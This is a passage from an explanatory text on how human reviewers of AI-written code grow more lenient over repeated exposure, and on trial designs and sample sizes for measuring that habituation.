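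Field data show a similar drift over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code by 400 people who each did at least ten. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. This looks like habituation, but the AI systems received updates during the seven months and may have improved. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could distinguish between these explanations. A trial could distinguish between them because the researchers would know which answers were wrong.

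Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design for separating these effects. Some people have the AI tool throughout, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. Applied to objections, the hit rates in the eighth week might look like this:

| Reviewer's experience of objections | Errors caught in week 8 |
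|---|---|
| Never had them | 50% |
| Had them for the first time that week | 70% |
| Had them from the start | 55% |
| Had them until week 7, then lost them | 45% |

The immediate gain is 20 points, but habituation reduces it to a lasting 5. When the objections are withdrawn, reviewers who had received them do 5 points worse than those who never did, perhaps because they have come to depend on the objections. A trial with a single session would find only the 20-point gain. The researchers would also need each group's false-alarm rate to tell whether reviewers had become worse at distinguishing errors from correct output or had only become less suspicious.

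Wang and Baiocchi also warn against showing each reviewer objections on a random half of her cases. Her experience with those cases could change how she handles the rest, which would bias the comparison. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of decision aids had accounted for changes in people's behaviour over time.

Confirming a small lasting effect takes many reviews. To detect a difference between 50 and 55 percent with the same power as before, each group would have to judge about 1,560 wrong answers. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, each group would have to review about 31,000 answers in total, nearly three times as many as Yu and colleagues' 400 reviewers completed in seven months.
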